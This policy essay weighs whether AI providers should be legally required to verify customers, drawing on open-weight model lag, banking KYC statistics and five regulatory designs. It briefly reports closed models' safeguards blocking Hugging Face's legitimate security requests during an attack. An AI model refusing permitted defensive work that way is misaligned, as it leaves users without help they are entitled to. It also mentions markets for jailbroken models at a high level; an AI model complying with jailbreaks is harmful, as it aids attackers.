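The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. AISI also tests models on chemistry and biology, but making a biological weapon takes materials and laboratory skill as well as instructions. The first premise therefore holds for some capabilities of a small number of models.

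### Premise 2: people get the help through services that a provider can close

A customer check can't stop a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and runs it himself. How much a duty can achieve depends on how far these models lag behind the closed ones.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI engineer, has measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. According to Headtopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary of his analysis, he counts from the release of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well to the date the developer published the open model's weights. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a Claude model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Most other leading open-weight models were two to six months behind.

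Raschka uses a general score, and the lag in hacking could be different. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months for two open-weight models from 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The true lag may be somewhat longer, because *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions.

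In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, security expert Bruce Schneier argues that large companies can make their models report malicious prompts but that models on people's own machines will not. He thinks this defeats the case for monitoring, and he expects such reporting to gain "a few months at best".

A delay of a few months could still prevent attacks if hospitals and software companies use a new model to find and repair their weaknesses before criminals get an equivalent. Otherwise, the delay would help very little. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the abilities in the Zero Energy test during 2027, so a law that took two years to pass would come too late for those abilities. A legislature would have to write the duty to cover whichever models were ahead at the time, and to release older models as open-weight ones caught up.

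The best open-weight models are also hard to run. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that one recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the top one on the same index. Most criminals would therefore have to rent chips or use a copy hosted by someone else, and a host can also close an account. But a duty that covered only the developers of closed models would miss those hosts, and many of them are abroad.

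The NCSC's evidence from November gives reasons both for and against expecting customer checks to work. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers combined their tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers of AI APIs. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had already described underground markets for jailbroken models and AI hacking services. No customer check can reach attackers who run open models on their own hardware, but companies that rent out chips or host open models could check attackers who use those services. The original API provider could cut off attackers who buy access from illegal resellers if it could tell which accounts the resellers were using.

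### Honest users who move to open models

A strict duty could also drive away customers the provider wants to serve. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, was under attack, it asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The security company Hacktron gives a similar reason for testing open models. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini worry that a closed model might become subject to export controls, or that its developer might quietly restrict security work.

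These defenders were reacting to safeguards and export controls, not identity checks. Better vetting might even have kept them, because a provider that knew who they were could have relaxed the safeguards. Identity checks have annoyed other customers. After Anthropic introduced them, some users announced that they were cancelling or moving to competitors, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude*, though their posts don't show how many left.

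@IT also reports that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026. Identity checks don't explain much of this rise, since the Chinese models are far cheaper. But it shows that many businesses can switch if a check becomes troublesome enough.

### Premise 3: knowing customers deters misuse or exposes it

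Banks have the longest record of KYC, and the Cato Institute's essay uses that record as its main evidence against KYC for AI. According to the essay, in a single year the Bank Secrecy Act cost $59 billion, produced 28 million reports on customers and led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The figures come from Cato's Nicholas Anthony, who explains how he reached them in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026) and repeated them in testimony to Congress in May.

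The number of reports is correct. The categories in FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) add up to about 28.7 million. But only 4.8 million were suspicious activity reports. Another 21.5 million recorded large cash transactions, which banks must report whether or not anything looks wrong. Most of the rest were declarations that account holders filed about their own foreign accounts.

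The 275 investigations are an estimate for one agency. Anthony assumed that the criminal division of the IRS opened 2,631 investigations, the average of earlier years, because the real figure for 2025 was not yet available. FinCEN reports that 11.7 percent of the division's new investigations began with a filing under the Act, and that 89.3 percent of those began with a suspicious activity report:

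- Investigations that began with any filing: 2,631 × 0.117 ≈ 308
- Investigations that began with a suspicious activity report: 308 × 0.893 ≈ 275

Anthony's figure therefore leaves out about 33 investigations that began with other filings, mostly cash reports. That error is small, but the figure also excludes every other agency, which matters much more because FinCEN lets 464 agencies search the reports.

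The $59 billion comes from a 2023 study of what financial companies spend on preventing financial crime, conducted by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services. That spending usually includes work that other laws require, such as sanctions screening. The cost and the number of investigations also come from different years. Dividing $59 billion by 275 gives more than $200 million per investigation, but the result means little because the money also paid for things not counted in the 275.

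Investigators use the reports far more often than they start cases from them. FinCEN states that 88.6 percent of the cases the IRS division opened in 2025 had at least one filing on the main suspect. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some connection to the reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a survey of six federal agencies in *Fighting Money Laundering with the Bank Secrecy Act*. More than 72 percent of staff had used reports to find new suspects or expand an investigation.

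These figures have weaknesses too. A suspect who often handles cash will have filings whether or not those filings helped an investigation, and FinCEN does not state how many of the FBI's arrests depended on a report. Anthony reasonably concludes from the pattern that if reports mostly help after investigators have a suspect, the investigators could get the records with a warrant. That is a better argument against automatic reporting than against keeping records, since a warrant is useless if the bank never wrote down who the customer was.

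None of these numbers measures deterrence. Nobody knows how many criminals avoided banks because they had to show a passport, or how many moved their money another way. The Cato essay gives the example of "structuring", or splitting a large cash deposit into several below $10,000 to avoid a report. People still do this, although Congress made it a crime. The essay predicts that AI customers will find it even easier to split their work across accounts, providers and open-weight models, so KYC will distinguish candid customers from evasive ones better than it distinguishes innocent customers from guilty ones.

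There is less direct evidence for AI. Providers' reports on misuse show that monitoring can expose attackers, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that capable attackers may avoid those models to escape detection. If some do, Anthropic's checks have deterred them from using Claude but may not have prevented their attacks. A provider could learn more by introducing a check for a random half of new accounts and comparing how much misuse it later found in each half.

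### Premise 4: milder measures do not suffice

A provider can reduce misuse without knowing its customers' names. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A provider can judge that risk from an account's behaviour instead of identity documents.

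The Cato essay argues that governments should test three other measures before they consider KYC: heavier penalties for cybercrime, more money for law enforcement agencies, and support for better basic security. The case for basic security is strong. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports the NCSC's finding that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

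The case for heavier penalties is weaker because, by the essay's own account, US subpoenas have little force in many of the countries where attackers live. Waiting for the results of a long policy experiment would also use up the few months in which closed models are ahead.

A model that has only the prompt cannot distinguish a hospital's security tester from a ransomware crew, so better training cannot make it refuse only the crew. This is the best support for the fourth premise, but it applies only to requests that are dangerous from one sender and useful from another. The milder measures can be enough for ordinary requests and for requests that nobody should get help with.

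*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and purposes, in addition to training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring their use. Each measure can catch some of the misuse that the others miss.

### Premise 5: the burdens are proportionate

GAO has better evidence of what KYC costs a bank than the $59 billion figure. It examined 11 banks' direct costs of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. Compliance took up about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. On average, verifying customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of the compliance cost and reporting for 28 percent. An AI law that required identity checks but no suspicious activity reports would avoid one of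 the two most expensive duties.

The burden depends mostly on how many people the law covers. An identity check with Persona usually takes less than five minutes. If 100 million users each spent five minutes on one, the checks would take more than 8 million hours, nearly all of it on people who posed no danger. Vetting 5,000 security firms would take far longer per firm, but no one else would have to be checked.

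On privacy, the Cato essay warns that descriptions of customers' security work could reveal their product plans or their clients' unfixed vulnerabilities. A law that made a provider collect such descriptions from thousands of firms would create a list of targets for attackers. Banks must keep certain records for five years, and the essay warns that regulators would want the same for AI logs. A legislature can reduce this danger by requiring the provider to record only that a firm passed the check, and by setting a maximum storage period as well as a minimum.

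The banking record gives some reason to doubt that a legislature would keep such a duty small. GAO found that law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4 percent of cash reports between 2014 and 2023. The $10,000 threshold has not changed in decades. If it had been adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer cash reports. Congress ordered cuts in reporting in 1994 and a review of the threshold in 2020, according to the Cato essay, yet banks filed more cash reports in 2025 than in any of the three previous years. An AI law could make each requirement lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

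### Premise 6: providers will not do enough voluntarily

US federal policy still relies on companies to act by choice. Tam notes in *United States* that the administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, and that several bills in Congress would require audits and incident reports but none has become law. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

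Competition makes voluntary checks hard to sustain. A provider that demands more from customers than its rivals do may lose business, and a criminal needs only one provider with weak checks. The 2026 dispute over data retention illustrates this commercial pressure, since Anthropic began exempting some large customers from its 30-day rule within three months.

The same dispute also supports the other side. Customers' objections and OpenAI's competing offer pushed Anthropic towards monitoring data that customers store themselves, which protects their privacy better than its first rule did. If a law in June 2026 had required providers to store the data, neither company could have offered this. Both companies also introduced vetting for cybersecurity work without being legally required to, and they have commercial reasons to keep out customers who copy their models or damage their reputations.

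The sixth premise is therefore weak for companies that already vet customers and stronger for those that don't. A law could make every provider in a country meet the same minimum standard, but it could not bind foreign hosts of open-weight models, and customers who disliked the standard could switch to those hosts.

A common minimum can also protect large companies from small ones. Suppose a KYC programme costs $3 million a year, however many customers a provider has. That is 0.03 percent of revenue for a provider that brings in $10 billion a year, but 20 percent for a start-up that brings in $15 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have already built their systems, so a legal duty would cost them little and could keep competitors out. GAO's figures for banks show a similar but smaller gap. Abroad, the worry is about American companies in general. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison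 and Triolo, 2024) quotes French experts who feared that the US plan for cloud companies would "reinforce American dominance".

A duty that applied only to the most dangerous capabilities would avoid much of this, because few start-ups can afford to train models that have them. Small firms could still suffer as customers. A new security company without certified testers or past clients may fail the vetting that an established rival passes, and would then have to compete using a weaker model.

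### Five designs for a duty

A legislature could choose among five main designs or combine them. Every design depends on the sixth premise, because without it there is no reason for a law. For each design, the table shows the form the other five premises must take.

| Design | Premises 1 and 2: dangerous help, through a service that a provider can close | Premise 3: knowing customers works | Premises 4 and 5: milder measures fail, and the burden is fair |
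|---|---|---|---|
| Universal identity checks | Must hold even for ordinary models | Having to show a passport must put criminals off | Must hold for every user |
| Checks above a usage threshold | Must hold for heavy use | Heavy use must be a sign of danger | Must hold for heavy users, who are mostly businesses |
| Vetted access to dangerous capabilities only | Must hold for the listed capabilities | Proof of real work must separate testers from criminals | Must hold for people who want those capabilities |
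| Verification of organisations only | Must hold for the models that organisations can use and individuals cannot | Criminals must find it hard to create or borrow a company | Must hold for organisations and for the individuals who lose access |
| Identity held by a third party and unsealed on legal order | Must hold for whichever models the law covers | The risk of exposure must deter, or a name must help investigators later | Easier to meet, because the provider never learns the name |

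The case for checking every customer depends on the least plausible versions of the premises. Most people use AI for tasks that don't help anyone commit a crime, and open-weight models can do nearly all of those tasks.

Egan and Heim proposed a usage threshold for companies that rent out chips. It suits those companies but would work poorly for an API. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's network at a median cost of $168, which the six-person company that checks code for security holes might spend in a few days. A threshold low enough to catch that attack would also catch most businesses, and attackers could still split their work among accounts, as the resellers who served Chinese laboratories did.

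Vetted access best fits the evidence for the first and fourth premises, because it covers only requests where the right response depends on who is asking. Its main difficulty is deciding which capabilities to list. The Cato essay points out that authorised break-in tests, vulnerability research and routine repairs could all count as "cyber-related", and that a provider facing penalties for missing a risky customer would flag every doubtful customer. A legislature could reduce this problem by listing specific functions, such as writing a working exploit for somebody else's system, and leaving code review and repair open to all.

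If providers had to verify only organisations, they would collect much less personal data, and business registers would make part of the work easy. But if the law lets individuals use the same models unchecked, criminals will sign up as individuals. If it bars individuals, it excludes independent researchers, who find many security holes. Neither version stops somebody who steals a verified company's API key.

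With sealed identity, a separate body checks the customer's passport and gives the provider only a code, which the provider can block. Police need a court order to learn the name. This matches how investigators mostly seem to use bank records, after they already have a suspect. Sealing identity also keeps names apart from prompts, so a thief would have to break into two organisations to connect them. But the sealed name does not help the provider decide whether to answer the hospital's tester unless the separate body also certifies her work.
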